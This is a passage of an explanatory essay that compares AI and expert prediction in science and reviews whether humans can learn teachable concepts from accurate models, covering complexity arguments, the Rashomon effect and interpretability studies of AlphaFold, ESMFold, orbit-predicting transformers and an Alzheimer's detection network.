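BrainBench's experts each judged nine summaries without looking anything up, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to using outside resources. The models had no search tool either, but they had been trained on far more of the literature than any person could read.

In a later test, the best model's lead over experts was much smaller. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest required a number or a description of the outcome. Fifteen language models scored between 14% and 26%. Experts in the matching subfields, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have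 since released stronger ones, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing which of their predictions to trust. On questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, the experts scored about 5%, and on those they considered very feasible, about 80%. The models scored around 20% however feasible they rated the question. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings were. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. The difference may come from how confidence was measured, since Luo and colleagues used the gap between the two perplexities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves.

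*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to AI research. The task was to pick which of two competing ideas for reaching the same goal had done better in published tests. Ordinary language models did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, a model with further training for the task scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%. The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

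### Would more time or more people close the gap?

AlphaFold's lead in predicting protein shapes seems to be in quality rather than speed, since many groups had worked for decades without closing the gap. According to Lupas and colleagues, overall progress in CASP, the field's prediction contest, largely stopped after the 2002 round and did not resume until 2016, despite billions of dollars in public funding. Neural networks and better statistics for finding residues that evolve together then restarted it.

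Lupas and colleagues go further and suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind, because brains did not evolve to analyse the tangled correlations that neural networks pick up. This is a guess, since a long failure does not prove that success was impossible. People also caught up with AlphaFold 2 in one sense, by building programs that are about as accurate, but this did not make them any better at predicting a shape without such tools. AlphaFold's lead over people is the clearest case of quality among these examples.

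The hurricane lead is harder to classify because forecasters have about three hours to produce each forecast, and nobody has tested what they could do with three days. Pooling more forecasts does not seem to help much. The weighted consensus combines the forecasts of multiple models, and for forecasts three days ahead its error was 31% larger than DeepMind's in the Atlantic and 26% larger in the eastern Pacific.

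Forecasters might catch up if given years instead of hours. Their errors in Atlantic forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, or roughly 7% a year. At that pace, they would close an 18% gap in about three years. But most of the gains came from better models and observations rather than from forecasters thinking harder, and progress in the eastern Pacific has levelled off. DeepMind's lead over forecasters using today's methods may be one of quality, but it is modest.

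For BrainBench, more people might be enough. Suppose each expert has a 63.4% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of *n* experts is right, for odd *n*, is

*Σ C(n, k) × 0.634ᵏ × 0.366ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* experts out of *n*. Five experts voting together would be right 74% of the time, and eleven would be right 82% of the time, slightly more than the average model. Real experts would gain less, because they share training and assumptions and so tend to make the same mistakes. Luo and colleagues collected about five judgments on each summary, which is enough to test a vote of five but not of eleven.

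Experts might also do better with more time, since they could read about the subject before answering. A fair test would have to keep them from looking up the study itself, which is easy to find online. Luo and colleagues think the models do well because they combine findings from a literature too large for any one person to read. If so, the models' lead would come from the amount of literature they cover, and a big enough team could divide up the reading.

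There is also evidence that the models work differently from a team of human readers. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench. These models must have used statistical patterns that survive the reversal, and people might not notice such patterns however many papers they read.

The study of AI research ideas is the only one of these language-model comparisons that pooled its experts' judgments. Each human prediction combined the views of five people, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it, but these predictions were no better than chance. Voting cannot help when the individual voters are guessing, and the same would apply to eye doctors trying to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. However, each expert spent only about nine minutes on a prediction, which is very little for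 judging two research ideas. In a better test, each expert would have a day per pair, access to earlier papers and several hundred pairs to judge.

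## Why an accurate model may hold nothing a person can learn

AlphaFold predicts protein structures more accurately than specialists who work without it, so its network must contain something they lack, but they may not be able to learn it. The network's rule for turning sequences into shapes may be too long for anyone to remember or require more calculation than a person can do. It may also combine thousands of small effects, so that knowing a few of them helps little. These explanations are possible, but none of them proves that a particular model contains nothing a person can learn.

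### The length of the rule

A rule's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest possible description. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines it for any function *f*, which could be AlphaFold's mapping from sequences to shapes:

*K(f) = length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x*

A table of the squares of the first billion whole numbers would fill a library, but its complexity is very low because a short rule, "multiply the number by itself", can replace it. No short rule can replace a table of a billion random digits.

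*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) puts AlphaFold 2 at 93 million parameters and describes them as a compressed representation of folding that no human has written down. At 32 bits each, they take up 372 megabytes, as much as about 124,000 pages of plain text. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses this limit to argue for very small models. Long-term memory holds far more, but *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) cites an estimate that a person stores only about 1.5 megabytes in learning a language.

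Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows how many rules Go would take, but Lillicrap and Kording think the list has a heavy tail, so a player who learned any small number of the rules would still have a lot to gain from the rest.

But the parameter count is only an upper limit on the length of the rule. A network with 93 million parameters could compute only whether a number is even, if most of its parameters did nothing or duplicated one another. Engineers can shrink networks that classify photographs from millions of parameters to about 100,000, though the result is no easier to read. The rule can also get shorter during training while the number of parameters stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes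 networks that seem only to memorise their examples for a long time, then abruptly begin to do well on new ones. By several measures, these networks usually become simpler inside when this happens.

A short description is not always teachable either. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but Lillicrap and Kording attribute most of the trained network's information to its data, which come from a complicated world. AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so its training code, the rules of chess and a starting value for the random numbers would in principle be enough to recreate the whole network. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore far below what its parameter count suggests. A grandmaster could read that program and learn no chess from it, because running it takes enormous computation. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a person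 needs a rule that is both short and quick to apply.

Rao proves that any explanation simpler than the model must give a different output for some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a shorter program with identical outputs would itself be the shortest description. The result is not much of an obstacle to teaching, because a concept only has to make an expert more accurate, not reproduce the model. Rao also shows that an explanation covering a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one covering all of them. A biologist might learn a rule that works for one family of proteins. The value for teaching depends on how much accuracy the first few rules add.

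### Many small effects

The first few rules may bring almost none. Suppose an outcome depends on 1,000 features that are independent of one another, and each has a correlation of 0.03 with the outcome. The share of the outcome's variance that a set of independent features explains is the sum of their squared correlations. For all 1,000 features this is

*1,000 × 0.03² = 0.90*

and for any five it is

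*5 × 0.03² = 0.0045*

A model that uses every feature explains 90% of the variance, while a person who has learned five explains 0.45%.

The difference is just as stark if the task is to say whether each case will turn out above or below average. If everything follows a bell curve, a prediction whose correlation with the outcome is *ρ* gets this right with probability

*1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π*

The model's correlation is √0.90, or 0.95, so it is right 90% of the time. The person's correlation is √0.0045, or 0.067, so they are right 52% of the time. If they were guessing before, with 50% accuracy, learning five features has closed about 5% of the gap between chance and the model's accuracy. Experience would not help much either. A correlation measured on *n* cases has a standard error of roughly 1/√*n*, so an observer would need about 4,400 cases before a correlation of 0.03 was two standard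 errors above zero.

Some successful programs do work like this. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called the approach "digging it out in small pieces". One of his examples is a program that read handwritten digits using many thousands of small geometric features and averaged the results of over 1,000 decision trees. It got 0.7% of digits wrong, close to the limit of human readers. But people read digits about as well without knowing any of those features, because they have absorbed the cues through years of practice. So even when a prediction depends on thousands of small effects and offers no useful concept, people may still be able to learn to make it as a skill.

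The 1,000-feature example also assumes that the features' effects differ in size and direction, which makes the rule long. If every feature pushed the outcome in the same direction by the same amount, the whole model would be "add them up", which anyone could learn and apply with a calculator and enough measurements.

Real features also overlap, so a few of them may carry most of the information. Breiman describes 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that everyone would survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, cut the error to 12.3% using 19 measurements. With just one measurement, its error was 14.3%, which is about three-quarters of the improvement. A second measurement did equally well alone, because the two were close to duplicates. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had ranked two other measurements highest.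 Nobody could read the forest itself, but it was used to find a single useful measurement that a doctor could remember. The sample is small, however, and the last two percentage points amount to three patients.

Physicists summarise far larger numbers of small effects. Nobody can list the motions of all the molecules in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions. Lillicrap and Kording warn against expecting the same of brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The philosopher Eric Winsberg makes a related point about proteins in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*. One can predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms, but a protein's shape depends on individual atoms, hydrogen bonds and the surrounding water, all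 acting at about the same scale, so an average would discard the details that determine the shape.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to work through about a million steps.

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. A block of 101 black cells therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so we can predict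 that it will disappear at step 51 without running the rule. Rule 110 is just as short, but it is irreducible because it can simulate any computer program.

If protein folding were irreducible, the only way to get from a sequence to a shape would be to simulate the atoms. If the weather were, a forecaster would have to solve the equations of the atmosphere step by step. Neither a concept nor a neural network could replace that work. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. A network that predicted the paths of three bodies under gravity had the same weakness. Wolfram accepts that if a network had solved the three-body problem, it would have shown that the problem was reducible.

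By the same reasoning, AlphaFold's success without simulating the atoms is evidence that folding is reducible, at least for natural proteins and at the level of detail biologists want. Wolfram's theory allows for this, because even an irreducible process contains "pockets" that someone can predict with little computation. Wolfram suspects that AlphaFold mostly matches pieces of a protein to pieces in its training data and joins them, but he also suspects that such networks have found regularities nobody knew about. If a few of these recurred often, they would be new scientific results, and a person might be able to learn them.

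*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* disputes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaFold's success was predictable. In the post's summary, he argues that proteins fold reliably and evolution kept finding ones that do, so the problem must have a benign structure that machine learning could recover. Even if Yudkowsky is right, a person may not be able to learn the structure that a neural network recovers.

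Irreducibility therefore better explains why AI fails at some predictions than why people cannot learn from its successes. Weather probably includes both reducible and irreducible problems. Wolfram expects networks to do well on the reducible aspects and badly on the rest. DeepMind's hurricane model beat the forecasters on storm tracks but not on wind strength, which fits this idea, although a difference in the training data could also explain it.

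A weaker version of the argument does apply to AlphaFold, because a shortcut for a computer may still be far too long for a person. AlphaFold's calculation for a protein such as ORF8 takes much less work than a simulation, but nobody could do it by hand in a useful amount of time.

People may not need so much detail, however. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of each automaton into blocks and looked for a rule that predicts the blocks without tracking the cells inside them. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. They treated every three cells as one large cell, which counts as black only if all three are black. The large cells follow rule 128 exactly, with one step for every three of the original, so a person can predict when a large black area will vanish.

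They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. Not all of these descriptions were easier to predict than the original, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the simple description they found for it is trivial. It shows only that a particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Their result still undermines the inference that if there is no short cut to every detail, there is no short cut to anything useful. For example, a biologist may want to know only whether two parts of a protein touch, which is much less than the motion of every atom.

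### Equally accurate models

Even if nobody could learn an AI system's own rule, a different rule might predict just as well. Breiman noticed that very different models often have almost the same accuracy, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, a statistician who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available measurements can choose the five in 142,506 ways, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations, and only one measurement appears in more than one of them.

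Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity. In his paper, forests of decision trees beat single trees on all ten data sets, but nobody can follow how 100 trees vote together. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect supports the opposite conclusion, since a large collection of accurate models probably includes a simple one.

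The formal argument comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They define the set of good models as

*{f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}*

where *L* is a model's error on the training data, *f\** is the best model and *θ* is the extra error one is willing to accept. Imagine each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every point has a simple model within a distance *δ*, then any ball of radius *δ* contains a simple model. So if the set of good models is large enough to contain such a ball, at least one good model is simple.

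Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Modellers respond by using simpler kinds of model, and a larger fraction of those perform similarly well. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately. In credit scoring, Bruce Hoadley reported that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

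Rudin does not extend the claim to every problem. Complex networks perform best in image recognition, where there is little noise because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also concentrates on noisy data in tables. Breiman's figures fit this distinction. A forest's error rate was only slightly lower than a single tree's at predicting diabetes (24.2% against 25.3%), but far lower at recognising printed letters (3.4% against 12.4%).

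Predicting protein structure is more like recognising letters, because for most proteins the sequence largely determines the shape. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues that if many different methods perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too. The methods at CASP14 did not perform equally well, since AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of the others on the hardest proteins. Other programs have since caught up, but they are also neural networks, so their success does not suggest that a simple model would work. A simple substitute is more plausible in medicine, where outcomes are noisy and the data are often a short list of measurements.

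### Simple laws behind complicated data

Science has often found short rules behind data that looked complicated. Winsberg's example is Newton, whose three laws of motion and one law of gravitation account for the orbits of planets, the flight of a ball and the tides.

Earthquake aftershocks are a more recent case. In 2018 a team trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur, using calculated changes in underground stress. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.58 for the classical stress measure. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched that score with a formula that had one input and two adjustable numbers. They then reached 0.86 with quantities that seismologists can measure, the distance *r* from the rupture and the average slip *d* along it, both in metres:

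*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d*

After one metre of slip, a place 10 kilometres from the rupture scores 0.71 and one 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. A student can learn from this that aftershocks cluster near the rupture and that more slip raises the risk at any distance. The network seemed well ahead of seismologists' formulas only because it was compared with a poor one.

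The simple laws discovered so far are a biased sample, so they give only limited reason to expect more. Textbooks are full of problems that turned out to have simple answers, and Wolfram points out that much of science has grown up around reducible phenomena. Newton's success with planets is weak evidence about proteins, which lack the separation of scales that made planets easy to model.

### Whether no concept exists or nobody has found one

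Although one example is enough to show that a model contains a teachable concept, there is no general way to rule out every possible concept and show that it contains none. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can work out the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary function. Researchers can find shorter descriptions, but they have no general way to tell whether they have found the shortest. Israeli and Goldenfeld had this difficulty even with cellular automata. They do not know whether a lack of computing power or something deeper kept them from simplifying the 16 rules that remained.

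A failed search for a simple, accurate model can wrongly suggest that none exists. Breiman judged decision trees to be good but not great predictors. Rudin objects that this was true of trees built by CART, not of all trees. CART, a 1984 program, builds a tree one split at a time and never checks whether a different tree would have been better overall. Newer programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

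Biologists have looked for a general folding code for almost seven decades without finding one, so a short and accurate code in familiar terms probably does not exist. A failed search is stronger evidence the more thorough it was, but for most of that time they had only the proteins to study, not a network that could already predict their shapes. They were also looking for a code that covered every protein, whereas a rule that improved experts' predictions for a single family would make part of AlphaFold's advantage over them teachable.

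## What inspection of the models has found

Biologists looking for a folding code can now examine the networks that predict proteins' shapes as well as the proteins. Interpretability researchers study what such networks represent and how they compute their output. In protein networks, researchers have found representations of electric charge, distance and other things that biologists already understood, along with signs that the networks memorised part of their training data. Nobody has yet extracted a new rule of folding. The best candidates for new knowledge come from medicine, where researchers have used trained networks to find a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease and a class of antibiotics.

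### Three ways to look inside a network

A linear probe tests whether a network holds a particular piece of information. Researchers record the network's activations *z* for many examples and fit a weighted sum that estimates a known quantity, such as the distance between two residues:

*estimated distance = w · z + b*

Researchers then test the same weights on new examples. The usual score, R², is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for.

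A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each set of the model's activations as a combination of a few of them. For example, it might replace the 1,024 numbers that describe one residue with 16 of 8,192 possible features. Training adjusts the dictionary until those few features reproduce the original numbers as closely as possible. Someone then has to look at the cases that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

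Researchers test what the network uses by changing some activations partway through the calculation and seeing what happens to the output. These interventions include copying in activations from a different input (patching), pushing activations in a chosen direction (steering) and removing a feature (ablation).

### Charge and distance in folding networks

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used patching, probes and steering on three networks. OpenFold is a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. Boltz-1 resembles AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. ESMFold uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of an alignment. Like AlphaFold 2, all three keep one set of numbers for each residue and another for each pair of residues.

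To find out when a network determines a local shape, the researchers ran it on a protein containing a hairpin, which is two strands lying side by side and joined by a tight turn. They then copied the activations from that run into the network's run on a protein with two helices in the same place. They also did the reverse. In about 10,000 attempts, replacing the activations throughout the network produced the shape from the first protein, whose activations were copied, about 40% of the time.

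For the successful cases, they then replaced the activations in only one of the 48 blocks at a time. Copying the numbers for individual residues worked best in the first block and rarely worked after the eighth. Copying the numbers for pairs of residues started to work around block 25 and was most effective near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold. The early blocks seem to pass chemical information about residues into the table of pairs, and the later blocks seem to turn that table into geometry.

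Charge is one kind of information that gets passed on. In natural hairpins, facing residues often have opposite charges, which attract each other and help to hold the strands together. Lu and colleagues found a direction for charge by comparing average activations:

*v = (average for positive residues − average for negative residues) ÷ length of the difference*

The researchers added a multiple of *v* to the residues in one helix and subtracted it from those in the other, as if the two had opposite charges. This steering produced hairpins in all three networks, mostly when it was applied in early blocks. In ESMFold, steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms further apart. In the late blocks, a probe predicted the distance between residues with an R² of about 0.9, and steering pairs of residues towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms also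 produced hairpins.

The three networks store this information in similar ways. Lu and colleagues used a linear transformation to convert OpenFold's numbers for pairs into ESMFold's format, then transplanted them into ESMFold. At best, this produced a hairpin about 15% of the time, compared with 22% for transplants within ESMFold. A pattern that recurs in separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run, although these networks share much of their design.

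The experiment showed that opposite charges promote hairpins in these networks. Biochemists had measured the same effect in real hairpins by 2003, so the result adds to knowledge of the networks but not of proteins. The experiment also covered only short stretches of chain. The altered structures had low confidence scores, and the researchers could not find amino-acid sequences that would fold into them.

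### Thousands of labelled features

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained sparse autoencoders at five depths of ESMFold, without choosing in advance which quantities to look for. They gave a language model the examples that activated each feature most strongly, and it wrote labels such as "leucine" or "long-range tertiary contact" for 8,567 features. They then mapped the links between features by estimating how strongly each one influenced features in later blocks.

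They report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. One supported link runs from a leucine feature to a feature for residues that touch despite being far apart in the sequence. This makes sense because leucine tends to be buried inside a protein, where residues from different parts of the chain meet. One unsupported link runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to one for disulfide bonds, which form only between two cysteines.

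The 73% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check was very lenient. A program, not a biochemist, judged the links by comparing the words in the labels with a table of accepted relationships. For leucine, the table accepts any of seven terms, including "helix", "core" and "long-range". For links between residues and pairs, the table matches the category "contact" with all four specific kinds of geometry, and the program leaves out pairs of the fifth, mixed kind, so a link between a contact feature and a pair feature cannot fail. Liu, Fan and colleagues do not report how many links would pass if someone shuffled the labels at random, and 73% would not be impressive if 60% passed that way.

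Their intervention is better evidence that the links exist. Ablating a feature changed the linked feature 1.42 times as much as a control change of the same size and a similar direction did. The effect was larger than the control's in 62% of cases, so many individual links may still be spurious.

Labels can also mislead. The feature that seemed best at detecting where sugars attach to proteins was mostly detecting asparagine, the amino acid to which these sugars attach. It scored 0.95, against 0.5 for guessing, but its score fell to 0.56 when the researchers compared only amino acids of the same type.

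### Disturbing AlphaFold 2's weights

The studies of charge and labelled features changed or recorded a network's activations. Mehta changed the trained weights of AlphaFold 2 itself, replacing each array of weights *W* with

*W′ = λ × G(W)*

where *G* blurs each weight slightly into its neighbours and *λ* is a number below 1 that shrinks them all. Mehta applied this to more and more of the 48 blocks and watched how the predicted structure came apart.

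The clearest result was for ubiquitin, a 76-residue protein whose unfolding biologists have studied for decades. As the disturbance grew, the contacts between residues broke in the same order of stability as in laboratory experiments. Random changes of the same size produced broken chains instead of partly unfolded proteins. AlphaFold 2's weights therefore seem to contain information about which parts of ubiquitin are most stable, even though its designers trained it only to predict finished structures. This fits the earlier finding that similar programs do not reproduce folding pathways, since a contact's stability is not the same thing as when it forms.

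Mehta used much smaller alignments than usual because AlphaFold 2's predictions changed less when it had more related sequences. The result might not hold for alignments of the usual size. The method was also less informative for two other proteins. Alpha-synuclein has no fixed shape, and five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different results for it. KaiB, a protein from the biological clock of certain bacteria, has two stable folds. AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of them, and no disturbance produced the other in any of the five versions.

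### Memorised shapes

KaiB is a fold-switching protein, meaning it can rearrange its helices and sheets into a different structure, as perhaps 4–5% of proteins can. These proteins are a good test of whether a network has learned general rules of folding, because the same physics accounts for both shapes.

Lee and Porter (2026) review the evidence in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* and conclude that AlphaFold relies on memorization. In the largest test, researchers generated about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switching proteins whose alternative shapes were in AlphaFold's training data, and obtained the alternative shape for 35% of the proteins. For proteins outside the training data, the success rate was one in seven.

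With only seven proteins, that comparison proves little. If the true success rate were 35% in both groups, the chance of one success or none in seven would be

*0.65⁷ + 7 × 0.35 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.23*

or nearly one in four. Other evidence for memorisation is stronger. AlphaFold 2 produced some alternative shapes from a single sequence in a single pass, so it could not have inferred them from positions that vary together. Bryant and Noé also retrained AlphaFold 2's design without any alternative shapes. Their version, CFold, still predicted 57% of the missing shapes, which shows that it had learned more than a catalogue. But its successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another, and it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins.

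Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree that memory explains the successes. They divided the related sequences into clusters and found that AlphaFold 2 could predict both shapes of two fold-switching proteins from certain clusters. AlphaFold 2 succeeded less often when they shuffled the columns in those clusters, which should destroy the signs of residues evolving together. Lee and Porter reply that the network can predict a shape this way only if it was trained on that shape. They ran 12 of the clusters through CFold and got no correct structure in 1,200 attempts. Both sides could be right, since the alignment might determine which memorised shape the network produces.

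*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested for memorisation by altering binding sites. CDK2 is an enzyme that binds ATP, a small, negatively charged molecule that cells use as fuel. The researchers replaced all 11 of the residues that hold ATP in place and had four programs, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, predict the resulting structure. One version replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and another with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. A third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

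The programs mostly left ATP in or near its usual pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The researchers then simulated the physics to test whether ATP could stay there. In the simulations, ATP was bound 61% of the time in the natural enzyme and 42% in the glycine version, but never in the other two. The programs may therefore have been right about the glycine version, where ATP could still bind to the protein's backbone. Their predictions for the other two were physically impossible or close to it.

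Memory of one particular structure can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four programs made the same mistake with MEK1, an enzyme bound to a drug-like molecule in a structure none of them had trained on. Masters and colleagues also altered the binding sites in 285 protein complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the natural complexes and still put it in the same place in 42–52% of the altered ones. So it responded to many of the changes, but not nearly enough.

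The researchers attribute this result to the programs' reliance on related proteins. Changing 11 residues barely affects which relatives a database search finds, so the network receives almost the same evidence. This shortcut is sensible for natural proteins, whose relatives usually bind similar molecules, but it is not a rule about how atoms attract and repel one another.

The programs showed some sensitivity to physics, though a response in the right direction could still be wrong. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with three positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. In a test with glucose, the researchers added methyl groups one at a time to weaken its binding. Another program, Chai-1, moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in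 their own simulation, the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after the first methyl group, and this fell to 6% only after the second.

The most plausible conclusion is that the networks have both learned some physics and memorised some of their training data. Hasyim (2026) reached this view of Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* by sampling the rarer structures it can generate. The samples included physically reasonable movements but were biased towards shapes close to the crystal structures in the training data. The review *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) gives memorisation a larger role, concluding from the binding-site tests that current models mostly interpolate within their training data.

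To the extent that AlphaFold's lead comes from memorised structures, biologists can't extract a general idea from it, because a memorised structure is an answer rather than a concept.

### A network that predicts orbits

Nobody knows what a complete folding code would look like, which makes it hard to say whether a network has found one. Planetary motion doesn't have this problem. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity. The force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

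*F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²*

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

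The researchers tested what the network had learned by giving it a little training on new tasks and checking how it generalised, without looking inside it. They made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of masses, positions and velocities, the quantities used in Newton's theory, and retrained a copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around those quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for situations in which the quantities were similar. Instead, they often gave different answers for very similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

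The next task was to predict the force itself. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated solar systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five different samples and got five different formulas. One was

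*F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))*

which leaves out distance altogether. When they repeated the exercise with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

The experiment shows that the network did not apply anything like Newton's law to the new task, even though it predicted orbits almost perfectly. The strange formulas shouldn't be taken as the network's own theory of gravity, because symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of predictions, including wrong ones.

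Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the network's design was to blame, and made three changes.

The first change Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made was to use raw coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network learned a separate set of numbers for every bin. The numbers for neighbouring bins were unrelated at first. Even after training, a probe could recover a bin's position only with an R² of 0.86, so the network represented positions imprecisely, which would have made distances hard to calculate.

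Raw coordinates let small errors build up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors.

Finally, they limited how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one approximately:

*next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²*

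The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Given 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

Probes found just this difference:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
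|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

The follow-up does not fully answer the original study. Its planets moved one at a time around a fixed sun of constant mass, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. The researchers probed the network instead of retraining it on a new task, so nobody knows whether it would pass Vafa and colleagues' test. They also chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and nobody knows what the equivalent limit would be for protein folding.

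Still, the experiment shows that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to which idea it contains. The more accurate network contained something like Kepler's ellipse, which any student can learn. A researcher who searched it only for Newton's law could easily have concluded that it contained no teachable concept. Similarly, AlphaFold might lack a physical folding code but contain some other regularity that people could learn.

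### Two discoveries in medicine

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to learn from a network that detects the disease. The network, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and analyses the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Its developer, Prima Mente, had used it to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people about as accurately as leading protein-based blood tests.

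Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to identify nine features that accounted for most of the network's ability to identify Alzheimer's, all closely related to the length of DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the network to rely on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that previous research had linked to the disease. Earlier probes had found information about both methylation and fragment length in the network.

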